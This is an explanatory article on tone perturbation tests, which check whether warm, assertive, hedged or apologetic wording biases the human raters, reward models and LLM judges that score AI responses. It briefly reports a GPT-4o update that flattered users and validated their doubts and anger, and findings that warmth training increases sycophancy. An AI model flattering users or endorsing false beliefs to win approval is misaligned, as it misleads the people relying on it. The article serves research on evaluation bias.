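# Testing whether warmth and confidence of tone bias the raters of AI responses

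## What is a tone perturbation test, and what counts as warmth bias?

A tone perturbation test checks whether tone affects the scores that people and programs give AI responses. The experimenter rewrites a response in a different tone (for example, warmer or more hesitant) while trying to keep the content the same, then compares the scores of the two versions. If the warmer version scores higher and only the tone differs, the tone caused the difference. This matters because AI companies use such scores to train language models and to decide which model is better, so a grader's preference for a pleasant or confident manner can shape the finished product.

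Both people and models do this grading, and the word "rater" covers either: anyone or anything that scores AI responses or chooses between them.

### Who rates AI responses, and what the ratings are for

Companies pay annotators to compare responses, chatbot users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and visitors to public comparison sites vote for the better of two answers. The annotators' work is used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single number as a score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

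Annotators can also score one response at a time, from 1 to 5 for instance, or record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Developers mostly train on the comparisons, as Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, and even an eight-point scale of preference usually shrinks to a plain win or loss before training. The standard way of turning wins and losses into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

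$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time, and if A leads by one point, it wins about 73 percent of the time. Suppose that annotators compare pairs with identical content and pick the warmer response 60 percent of the time. The score gap that fits those choices is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. A reward model that has learned this pattern will add about 0.4 points for warmth alone, and the training that follows will make warm responses more common whether or not they are better.

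Reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that models that rank responses accurately on a benchmark do well at this, but that the same accuracy does not guarantee good results in RLHF, which also depend heavily on the training set-up.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate responses in words, scores or choices. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these judges "generative" and reward models "discriminative" in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. LLM judges are cheap to run at scale and can grade open-ended answers without a reference answer, so researchers now widely use them for work they once paid people to do.

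Public leaderboards are based on votes. On Arena, a website where anyone can prompt two unnamed models, visitors vote before they see the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* describes how the site converts votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. Companies also test unreleased models there under codenames, so votes can influence which versions they release.

User ratings can mislead a company, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists that signal as a likely contributor, alongside other changes, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. Users in a small trial liked the new version, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly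 off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. Sycophancy involves more than tone, since a sycophantic response may endorse something false. A tone perturbation test is meant to separate the agreeable manner from the bad content.

### One answer in five tones

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils 2,000 metres above sea level. The answer is about 93 °C, lower than the 100 °C at sea level, because water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding air pressure, which falls with height. An experimenter could write that answer in five ways.

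| Tone | Response |
|---|---|
| Neutral | At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C. |
| Warm | What a lovely thing to wonder about! At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C. Take care up there! |
| Assertive | At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C. Use that figure. |
| Apologetic | I'm sorry, I should have answered this sooner. At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C. |
| Hedged | At 2,000 metres, water probably boils at about 93 °C, though I'm not certain. |

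A second set of five repeats these sentences with 97 °C in place of 93 °C, so all five are wrong by the same four degrees. The warm one reads "What a lovely thing to wonder about! At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 97 °C. Take care up there!"

Raters then score the ten responses for accuracy. Two versions that should differ only in tone form a matched pair, and the tone effect is the average difference in score over many such pairs, drawn from many different questions. If the warm 97 °C gets 2.6 points out of 5 and the neutral 97 °C gets 2.1, that pair contributes a difference of half a point. The test includes wrong answers because a rater who knows the physics will give the neutral 93 °C full marks, so warmth can't raise the score any further. A wrong answer can show whether a friendly tone raises the score of a false claim. Right answers are better for testing whether a hedge or an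 apology lowers the score of a true one.

The tones themselves need some care, because they overlap in ordinary speech.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. The definition draws on a theory in social psychology that treats warmth as a basic dimension of how people judge one another, based on whether they think the other person means to help or harm them. In text, signs of warmth include empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", an informal register and validating language. Validating language is hard to separate from content, because validating a feeling can slide into validating a false belief.

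Assertiveness is how forcefully a claim is delivered, while expressed confidence is how likely the wording makes the claim sound. A hedge lowers expressed confidence. The two usually go together, but not always. "I'd give it 60 percent, and don't let anyone talk you into more" is forceful but not very confident, while "I may be fussing, but I'm practically certain it's 93" is mild but very confident.

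Experiments often change the forcefulness of a response and its stated certainty at the same time. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) got assertive responses by telling models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. For the opposite, they asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" manner, as if the model did not know the topic. Zhou and colleagues' example of an assertive response opens with "Undoubtedly", which is forceful and also states certainty. If raters score such assertive versions higher, the cause could be the force, the stated certainty or both.

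An apology admits fault, which is different from hedging. For example, "Sorry, I gave you the wrong figure earlier, it's 93 °C" is apologetic but entirely confident. The apology in the table doesn't refer to a real mistake, since the user asked one question and got one answer. In a longer conversation, an apology would normally follow a mistake, so a rater could reasonably infer from it that the assistant had made one.

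### Why not compare warm and cold responses as they come?

Sorting real responses into warm and cold and comparing their average scores would be less work than a perturbation test, but the gap could reflect other differences between the responses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with sentiment. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, the gap between the average scores for positive and negative responses includes the effect of those flaws. It can be large even for a reward model that is completely insensitive to sentiment.

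Naturally warm responses may contain more mistakes than cold ones, and may also differ in length. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to write more warmly and found that their error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The warm models' responses were also shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877.

Comparing the average scores of warm and cold responses can mislead if one group is correct more often. Suppose a rater ignores tone and gives every right answer 5 points and every wrong answer 2. If 90 percent of the cold responses are right but only 80 percent of the warm ones are, the cold responses average 4.7 and the warm ones 4.4, so the rater looks biased against warmth. A rater who scored the same way but added 0.3 points for warmth would look unbiased, because both averages would be 4.7.

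The comparison that would settle the matter is with a counterfactual: the same response as it would have been with a different tone and everything else unchanged. Reber and colleagues write the quantity of interest as an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

$X$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is the response with the attribute (in this case, warmth), $Y(0)$ is the same response without it, $R$ is the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other. Rewriting tends to introduce off-target changes, meaning changes to anything besides the intended tone. Even in the boiling-point table, every toned version is longer than the neutral one.

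Social scientists ran experiments of this design long before language models existed. In a 1960 study described in Cargile's *Language Attitudes*, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues had four bilingual speakers record a passage in French and in English. Listeners on average rated the speakers kinder and more intelligent in English. Later studies used this "matched-guise" technique on accents. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than African-American-sounding ones.

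### When a tone effect is a bias

A tone effect is a difference in scores, and some such differences are justified. Zhou and colleagues define bias formally by separating a response's task-related quality, $Q$, from its task-irrelevant attributes, $Z$. An ideal judge's verdict depends only on $Q$. A judge is biased when changes in $Z$ systematically shift the verdict while $Q$ stays fixed.

This definition leaves open what belongs in $Q$, which depends on what the rater has to judge. If the rater is judging the accuracy of the boiling-point answer, warmth belongs in $Z$ and should make no difference. Warmth is part of $Q$ when the rater is judging how pleasant the answer is, and it would be odd to find the warm and neutral versions equally pleasant. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives "Which tone is kinder?" as an example of a question that calls for preference data because it has no right answer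 to check. Warmth bias is therefore a tone effect of warmth on a judgement that warmth should not affect, most clearly a judgement of factual accuracy.

Warmth is not a good reason for a rater who cannot check the figure to trust it. Warmth invites trust in a speaker's intentions, but a speaker with good intentions can still be wrong about how water behaves on a mountain. If the results of Ibrahim and colleagues carry over to these responses, a warm manner is, if anything, a faint sign of error. A rater who marked warm answers down for that reason would be reasoning sensibly about models in general but would still misjudge a matched pair, because both versions make the same claim.

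Overall scores are harder to interpret. Lambert says a reward model's single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface. Hosking and colleagues point out that a single score hides any trade-offs the annotator made. If the warm answer of 93 °C scores half a point higher overall than the neutral answer of 93 °C, the entire difference may reflect a legitimate taste for friendliness. Asking separately about accuracy and pleasantness helps. So does comparing a warm answer of 97 °C, which is wrong, with the neutral answer of 93 °C, because a rater who prefers the wrong answer has let tone outweigh the one thing the user wanted to know.

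How much tone should count also depends on the request. Zhou and colleagues class emotional tone as irrelevant to the task. That fits their example, in which a gloomy response correctly says 0.9 is larger than 0.11 and a delighted one says the opposite. It would fit much less well if someone asked for comfort after a bereavement.

Hedges need separate treatment because they can change what a response claims. "Probably about 93 °C, though I'm not certain" commits the speaker to less than "about 93 °C" does. When the doubt is genuine, the user should be told about it, and a wrong answer of 97 °C misleads less with a hedge than without one. A rater who prefers the hedged version may therefore be judging well. The case for bias is strongest when raters are asked only whether the figure is correct. If a rater then marks 93 °C incorrect because of the word "probably", the tone has caused a factual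 mistake. In the other direction, Hosking and colleagues found that annotators overlook more factual errors in assertive responses.

Finally, a rater may not know the answer. Somebody who has forgotten how much altitude matters might accept 97 °C in all five tones, which would produce poor accuracy scores but no tone effect. Zhou and colleagues call this judgement error and criticize earlier work for often counting it as bias. One of their examples is a response that gives the square root of 36 as 7, claiming that 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that prefers this response to the correct one has made an arithmetic error, which style need not have caused. To separate judgement error from bias, they measure bias only on comparisons that the judge got right before they altered the style.

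That restriction makes the measurement cleaner, but it also removes cases in which tone may matter most. Unlike a rater who knows the boiling point, one who doesn't has little to go on except the manner of the answer. Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts and are more likely to judge by surface properties than by those that take effort to check, like factuality. Ignorance is not itself bias, but it probably lets bias affect ratings more.

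## Do human raters reward assertiveness and miss factual errors?

Human raters tend to report fewer factual errors in answers that sound confident. In the best-known experiment on the question, they did so even though those answers contained more errors. Hosking and colleagues released that experiment in September 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The models they tested are now old, and their design doesn't rule out explanations other than tone. Later experiments varied expressed confidence while keeping more of the rest of the answer the same. Most of them find an effect in the same direction, though it is usually modest.

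### What lowers an overall score

Hosking and colleagues first examined what raises and lowers the overall scores people give, before turning to tone. They gathered 900 texts, consisting of summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts for the same tasks. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting the request, as when a summary changes what the article reported. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

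The researchers then used the errors to predict the scores:

$$\hat{s}_i = \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{10} \beta_j e_{ij}$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted score of text $i$, $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the text contains error $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_j$ is the number of points the error takes off the score. They fitted the weights with Lasso regression, which shrinks all the weights and sets to zero those that add little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four errors were also the rarest, so their zero weights are weak evidence that raters don't mind them. Raters would presumably mark down harmful text if they saw more of it.

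The people who gave these scores may care about truth but have missed many of the errors, since they weren't told to look for any. Raters who did look for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely. That fits this explanation, although people who have just ticked a box marked "factually incorrect" may also want their score to match.

The crowdworkers' labels scored 0.94 for agreement on refusals but only 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random mistakes in a label pull its weight towards zero, so refusal may lead partly because it is easy to recognise.

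In one attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses under the wrong prompt. The crowdworkers correctly rated these lower than the other response in the pair more than 97 percent of the time, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which people form a quick impression of a response and let it influence their judgement of each error. If so, a confident tone might make raters overlook real errors.

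### Assertive answers and the errors people reported

To test this, the researchers collected 1,500 new responses from five models. They dropped the reference texts and added Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. The models answered either with no special instruction or with one asking for high assertiveness, low assertiveness, complex language or simple language. The simple-language instruction, for example, asked the model to use short words, as if talking to a child. The crowdworkers saw the responses but not the instructions.

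One group marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each response was. The third group's ratings served as a manipulation check, which tests whether people perceive the intended difference in tone. They did, but they also found the simply worded responses less assertive.

Telling a model to sound certain might change how many mistakes it makes, as well as how it sounds. The authors therefore checked a subset of 300 responses themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true rates. The rates of factual error were as follows:

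| Hidden instruction | Rate found by crowdworkers | Rate found by the authors | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The authors found errors more often as the responses became more assertive, but the crowdworkers found them less often. Inconsistency followed the same pattern. The crowdworkers reported it at 58 percent of the authors' rate when assertiveness was low and 13 percent of the authors' rate when it was high.

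The last column compares rates and does not show which errors the crowdworkers caught. Suppose 25 of 100 assertive responses contain a factual error and the crowdworkers flag two responses. Their rate is 8 percent of the true rate, even if both flagged responses are correct and they caught none of the errors.

Complex wording did not seem to hide errors from the crowdworkers the way assertive wording did. They reported factual errors in 4.4 percent of the complex responses and 5.1 percent of the simple ones, but the authors also found errors in fewer of the complex responses (18.6 percent, against 25 percent of the simple ones).

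### Was it the tone?

The model wrote a new answer under each hidden instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. Given a prompt about how to make sloe gin and told to be cautious, the model Command 52B wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. It gave a recipe for sloe gin when told to be assertive. These responses are far from a matched pair, and rewriting one fixed answer would have come much closer.

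The authors partly solve this problem with their own check. They found about twice as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, so it is very unlikely that the crowdworkers' rate fell from 7.1 to 2.2 percent because the assertive responses were more accurate.

The study by Hosking and colleagues can't show that errors in assertive and cautious responses were equally easy to find. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, and a mistake in a two-sentence answer is easier to spot than one in the seventh step of a recipe. The form told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which implies roughly three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses, look for seven kinds of error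 in each response and give each an overall score. People working at that speed would miss more errors in long, detailed answers even if tone had no influence on them.

The results for repetition give some support to this worry. The authors found repetition in 10.5 percent of the highly assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found it in only 1.2 percent. Readers can see repetition without trusting the writer. If the crowdworkers missed it, they may have been reading quickly, or a good first impression may have made them less critical in general. Neither explanation requires them to have believed a claim because it sounded certain. However, the authors' figure is probably based on only six responses.

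Refusals complicate the comparison further. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, and the researchers left refusals out of their main results, which is understandable since a refusal contains few facts to check. But if the models refused more often on difficult questions, the remaining cautious responses would be answers to easier ones, which could bias the comparison. Hosking and colleagues also analysed the data with refusals included and report that their conclusions do not significantly change.

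The people who supplied the reference labels had also proposed the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Even if they didn't know which instruction had produced a response, they would almost certainly have noticed its tone. If they read the assertive responses with more suspicion, they would have found more errors there and made the crowdworkers look worse. Independent fact-checkers working from a plain list of each response's claims would have provided a better standard.

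Finally, the reference is small. It covers 300 responses across five instructions, or about 60 per instruction before refusals are removed. The authors' percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The crowdworkers' rates seem to cover the full set, since some are too low to come from so few responses.

With those counts, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the true error rate is 15 to 37 percent for the assertive responses and 6 to 25 percent for the cautious ones. The crowdworkers' rate of 2.2 percent for assertive responses is far below that interval, so they almost certainly reported too few errors in them. Their rate of 7.1 percent for cautious responses is within the interval, so it may be about right.

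The crowdworkers fell short of the authors by about 22 percentage points on assertive responses and 5 on cautious ones. The 17-point difference has a standard error of nearly 8, so it is only just significant by the usual test. The shortfall on ordinary responses was 16 points, and the further 6 points on assertive ones could easily be chance. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that people scrutinise an assertive answer less than a cautious one, but much weaker evidence that making an ordinary answer more assertive would hide additional errors.

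### Does training on human ratings make models more assertive?

Hosking and colleagues also found that overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may seem assertive because they are good.

Some of the correlation may come from the wording of the rating form. The question was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", under the heading "Persuasiveness", and a clear, complete answer is usually more persuasive than a muddled one, whatever its tone.

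The hidden instructions offer slightly better evidence about cause. Responses written under the instruction to be assertive got somewhat higher quality scores than ordinary ones, and cautious responses got the lowest. But the low scores may not be due to tone alone, since a cautious response that describes the wrong drink deserves a low score.

If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF should make language models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models. At a given level of quality, people found Llama 2 13B more assertive than the other models and Command 52B less assertive. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

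This evidence is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, because the comparison rests largely on one model from each of two companies, and the models differ in size and training data. Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores. The paper distinguishes Llama 2 by its "on-policy" training, which applied raters' preferences to responses the model produced during training. The prompts also differed. Llama 2 ran with a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, while Command used a template that Cohere has not disclosed. A proper test, which the paper leaves to future work, would train copies of one base model with and without RLHF and compare the results at equal quality.

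### Rewording the same answer

Several groups have since varied how confident an answer sounds while keeping its substance roughly fixed. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 participants a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's conduct was acceptable. The researchers had planted an error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail) in much of the reasoning. They changed individual words to make the reasoning sound hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"), and asked participants whether it contained a factual or logical error.

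Participants reported an error 50.4 percent of the time with hedged wording, 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording. This result is clearer than the one from 2023 because the reasoning itself stayed the same. It is a little surprising that people objected less to the confident wording, since "the man is definitely angry" is a stronger claim than "the man might be angry" and so is more likely to be wrong.

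The percentages appear to include reasoning with no planted error. Participants reported an error in 15.5 percent of those cases, compared with 39 percent when a step was missing and 69 percent when there was a contradiction. Confident wording could therefore have made real errors harder to notice, or made people more reluctant to report any error. Only the first would make people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The effect was largest for missing steps, where the reader has to notice an omission.

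Tone barely changed how much participants agreed with the model's verdict or how much they said they would trust it. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.56 for hedged wording and 2.70 for each of the other two tones. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) similarly reports that how authoritative a chatbot sounded did not affect how much people trusted it. An experimenter who only asks people how much they trust an assistant may therefore miss an effect of tone on how carefully they read.

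A much larger experiment measured perceived accuracy directly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a single screenshot of a chatbot conversation. They deliberately made some answers right and others wrong. For example, one version advised watering a snake plant sparingly and keeping it out of direct sun, while another recommended daily watering and direct sun. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

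On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence sign 3.77 on average, and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The sign affected ratings as much as actual accuracy did, even though it carried no information about accuracy. This is partly because actual accuracy had so little effect. Both differences are about a sixth of the typical spread between people's ratings. The interaction between the sign and actual accuracy was not significant, so there is no indication that people discounted confidence when an answer was wrong.

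However, most of these signs of confidence did not involve tone. Some participants saw a label or a speech bubble under the answer, and others saw a percentage (85 or 30). Only one kind of sign used wording, and that wording also made claims about evidence. Unlike a word such as "definitely", "Plant experts agree" gives a reader a reason to believe the advice. The result is good evidence that displayed confidence affects perceived accuracy, but weaker evidence about the effect of assertive prose.

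Warren and colleagues then told the participants whether the answer had been correct. After that, people's trust in the chatbot depended mainly on correctness, and the kind of sign they had seen no longer made a detectable difference. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, which likewise found that a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. Annotators who compare responses for training are seldom told which answers are correct, because the developer is using their judgements to find out which response is better.

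Stronger wording does not always have more influence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions on a sliding scale before and after reading an AI response. They had a language model rewrite a plainly worded response in hedged and emphatic versions, and also varied the amount of supporting detail. An emphatic response might include "undoubtedly", while a hedged one about the 2016 Olympics began "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro".

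Detailed responses in plain wording changed beliefs most, contrary to the researchers' prediction that more confidence would change beliefs more. Emphatic responses moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position, but persuaded fewer of them to switch sides. Participants were more likely to move away from the AI's position when it hedged. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so moving away from its position on them made people less accurate. Some of this movement came from misunderstanding the AI's position. People moved away from the position it had actually taken in 19.3 percent of all trials, but from the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2 percent.

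One explanation is that a plain statement already sounds confident. "Water boils at about 93 °C" expresses no doubt, so adding "definitely" may change little. That would also explain why, in the 2023 study, the contrast between cautious and assertive responses was much clearer than the one between ordinary and assertive responses. The results of Park and colleagues fit this explanation less well, since confident wording made a larger difference than hedging did. But their "neutral" wording included mild hedges such as "likely".

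### Should raters ignore a hedge?

A person who can't check an answer has good reason to consider how certain the speaker seems, provided that this certainty is informative. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested what happens when it is informative by asking people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Many of the questions were hard enough that most participants would have struggled without help.

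People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then had the models write explanations at three levels of expressed certainty and three lengths. Both certainty and length affected people's confidence in the answers, and longer explanations raised it even when the extra text made the answers no more accurate. This is another reason to be cautious about any experiment in which the assertive answers are also longer.

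Steyvers and colleagues next matched the wording to the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer. People's estimates came closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine prefaced its answers with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people following fewer of its wrong answers.

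A rater who lowers an accuracy score because of a hedge may therefore be using evidence. In a tone perturbation test, however, the experimenter adds hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge is not evidence of an error. The test can still measure how much raters rely on tone. Whether that reliance misleads them in practice depends on how well the tone of real models tracks their accuracy.

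Some models' confidence of tone has been a poor guide to their accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to answer exam questions with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate either way, so a reader could not have judged their accuracy from their tone. In English, 11 percent of GPT-4o's most confident answers were wrong, as were 38 percent of those from the smaller Llama model.

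People also disagree about how much doubt a given hedge expresses. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had crowdworkers read 10,000 phrases of varying certainty and score the confidence of each from 0 to 100. They collected 50,000 scores and used the most reliable workers to set an acceptable range for each level of confidence. Only about a quarter of the scores fell inside these ranges. Carelessness explains some of this, since a few workers gave 100 to outright refusals to answer. Still, a single hedged version in a tone test probably sounds quite doubtful to some raters and hardly doubtful to others.

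Differences between languages are easier to measure because the same person can read both. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each language they compared with English. Participants got difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and saw only the opening of a model's reply ("I think it's…"), without the answer. They chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. This removes almost all content from the experiment, but it also makes the task unlike ordinary rating, where people can read the answer and notice if it is absurd.

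People relied on the most confident phrases 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. The paper estimates how often somebody would rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying these figures by each model's error rate when it sounded certain. The estimates were 7.5 percent in English and 11.7 percent in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25 and 55 percent for the smaller Llama model. These are projections, because they combine people's choices about geography with the models' errors on exam questions, and nobody in the experiment saw a wrong answer.

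GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers themselves do, but people also relied more on hedged phrases in Japanese. Where hedging is normal, a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt. Translating a tone test word for word from English into Japanese would therefore weaken the treatment, and a smaller effect of hedging would not show that Japanese raters were less susceptible to tone.

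## How can the tone of a response be changed while its content stays the same?

An experimenter can make a matched pair in four main ways: by instructing a model to write a new answer in a given tone (as Hosking and colleagues did), by adding a set phrase to an existing answer, by having a language model rewrite the answer, or by editing it by hand. The table shows an invented warm version of "At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C" for each method.

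| Method | Warm version |
|---|---|
| New answer | Great question! Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, roughly 93 °C at 2,000 metres, so give your pasta a few extra minutes. |
| Added phrase | I'm so glad you asked! At 2,000 metres, water boils at about 93 °C. |
| Model rewrite | Lovely question! At 2,000 metres, your water will boil at 93 °C. |
| Hand edit | Good question. Up at 2,000 metres, your water will boil at about 93 °C. |

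### What each method keeps fixed

A new answer usually reads naturally because the model writes it in the intended tone from the start. But the content can change, since only the question stays fixed, and here the answer has gained some advice about pasta. A tone instruction can also change whether an answer is right. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) gave two models a range of system prompts (standing instructions for a whole conversation). The plainest prompt ruled out "emotional language, pleasantries, or supportive commentary". The one they took from Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the model to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while "transforming only your communication style".

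GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 91.5 to 84.6 percent when the friendly prompt replaced the plain one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these problems rose from 39.0 to 64.6 percent, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it organise its working, but its accuracy in medical reasoning halved. The direction of the change depends on the model and the subject, so no single correction would make friendly and plain answers comparable. An experimenter could keep only the pairs in which both answers are right, but the two answers might still differ in detail.

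Adding a phrase to an answer leaves the original wording intact, and researchers can add the same phrase to right and wrong answers. But the phrase makes the answer longer and may not suit it. Raters who repeatedly see "I'm so glad you asked!" may start to ignore it or guess what the experiment is about. Results for one phrase also may not hold for other kinds of warmth.

Shi and colleagues used this method on questions instead of answers, to see how models respond to emotional users. They wrote emotional sentences by hand and put one before or after each question. One arithmetic problem about typing speed ends with "I feel lost in a dark void, drowning in despair", which few people would write in a math problem. On a test of honesty, one model's score rose by 36.8 points when the sentence came after the question, but by only 12.0 when it came before. This result concerns models answering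 questions, but it is a good reason to vary both the phrase and its position in a test of raters.

A language model can rewrite a finished answer so that the new tone runs through the whole text, which often reads better than a phrase added at the start. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. To change the sentiment, they told the model to make the response positive or negative "but change *nothing* else". When the text was a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added "Just rewrite the question following the same instructions."

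Even so, some of the rewrites changed the facts. When asked to make a list of vegetables negative, the model changed "popular choices" to "unpopular choices". In another response, it changed what a criminal justice degree is "able" to do into what it is "unable" to do. A third response began with an apology and asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". Instead of apologizing and asking, the positive version began "Certainly!" and explained what Task Rabbit is.

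Rewritten text can also sound odd when the original has no tone to reverse. One response was a question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites for sentiment, the options were "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested confidence by having a model add phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to wrong answers and "It is possible that" to right ones. These examples test whether a confident tone can outweigh the truth. They are not matched pairs, because truth and tone change together. The researchers read 50 of the 500 examples and found that they sounded natural and kept the original facts. Even if all 50 were sound, as many as 6 percent of the full set could be faulty.

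A person editing by hand can recognize that "about" in "about 93 °C" is part of the content and keep it. But hand editing is slow, and its quality depends on the editor. An editor who expects raters to prefer warmth may unintentionally write the warm versions with more care. Using several editors who don't know the hypothesis, and having each of them write in every tone, would help.

A model can approximate a light edit made by hand if the prompt asks for one. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked two models for the smallest edits that would make a scientific finding sound more or less certain. The models typically changed two words to raise the certainty and three or four to lower it.

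### Rephrasing can change how certain an answer sounds

Those edits changed certainty deliberately, but in their main experiments Belem and colleagues looked for changes that nobody had asked for. They asked five language models to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each paraphrase with its original and decided which sounded more certain, or whether there was no clear difference. The table gives the percentage of paraphrases that sounded more or less certain than the original.

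| Model | Scientific findings | Radiology sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.3% |

The researchers also asked the models to rewrite the findings for a newspaper and simplify the radiology sentences for patients. Across all these tasks, the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty more often than it lowered it on radiology, but not on science. Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but lowered it more often on radiology.

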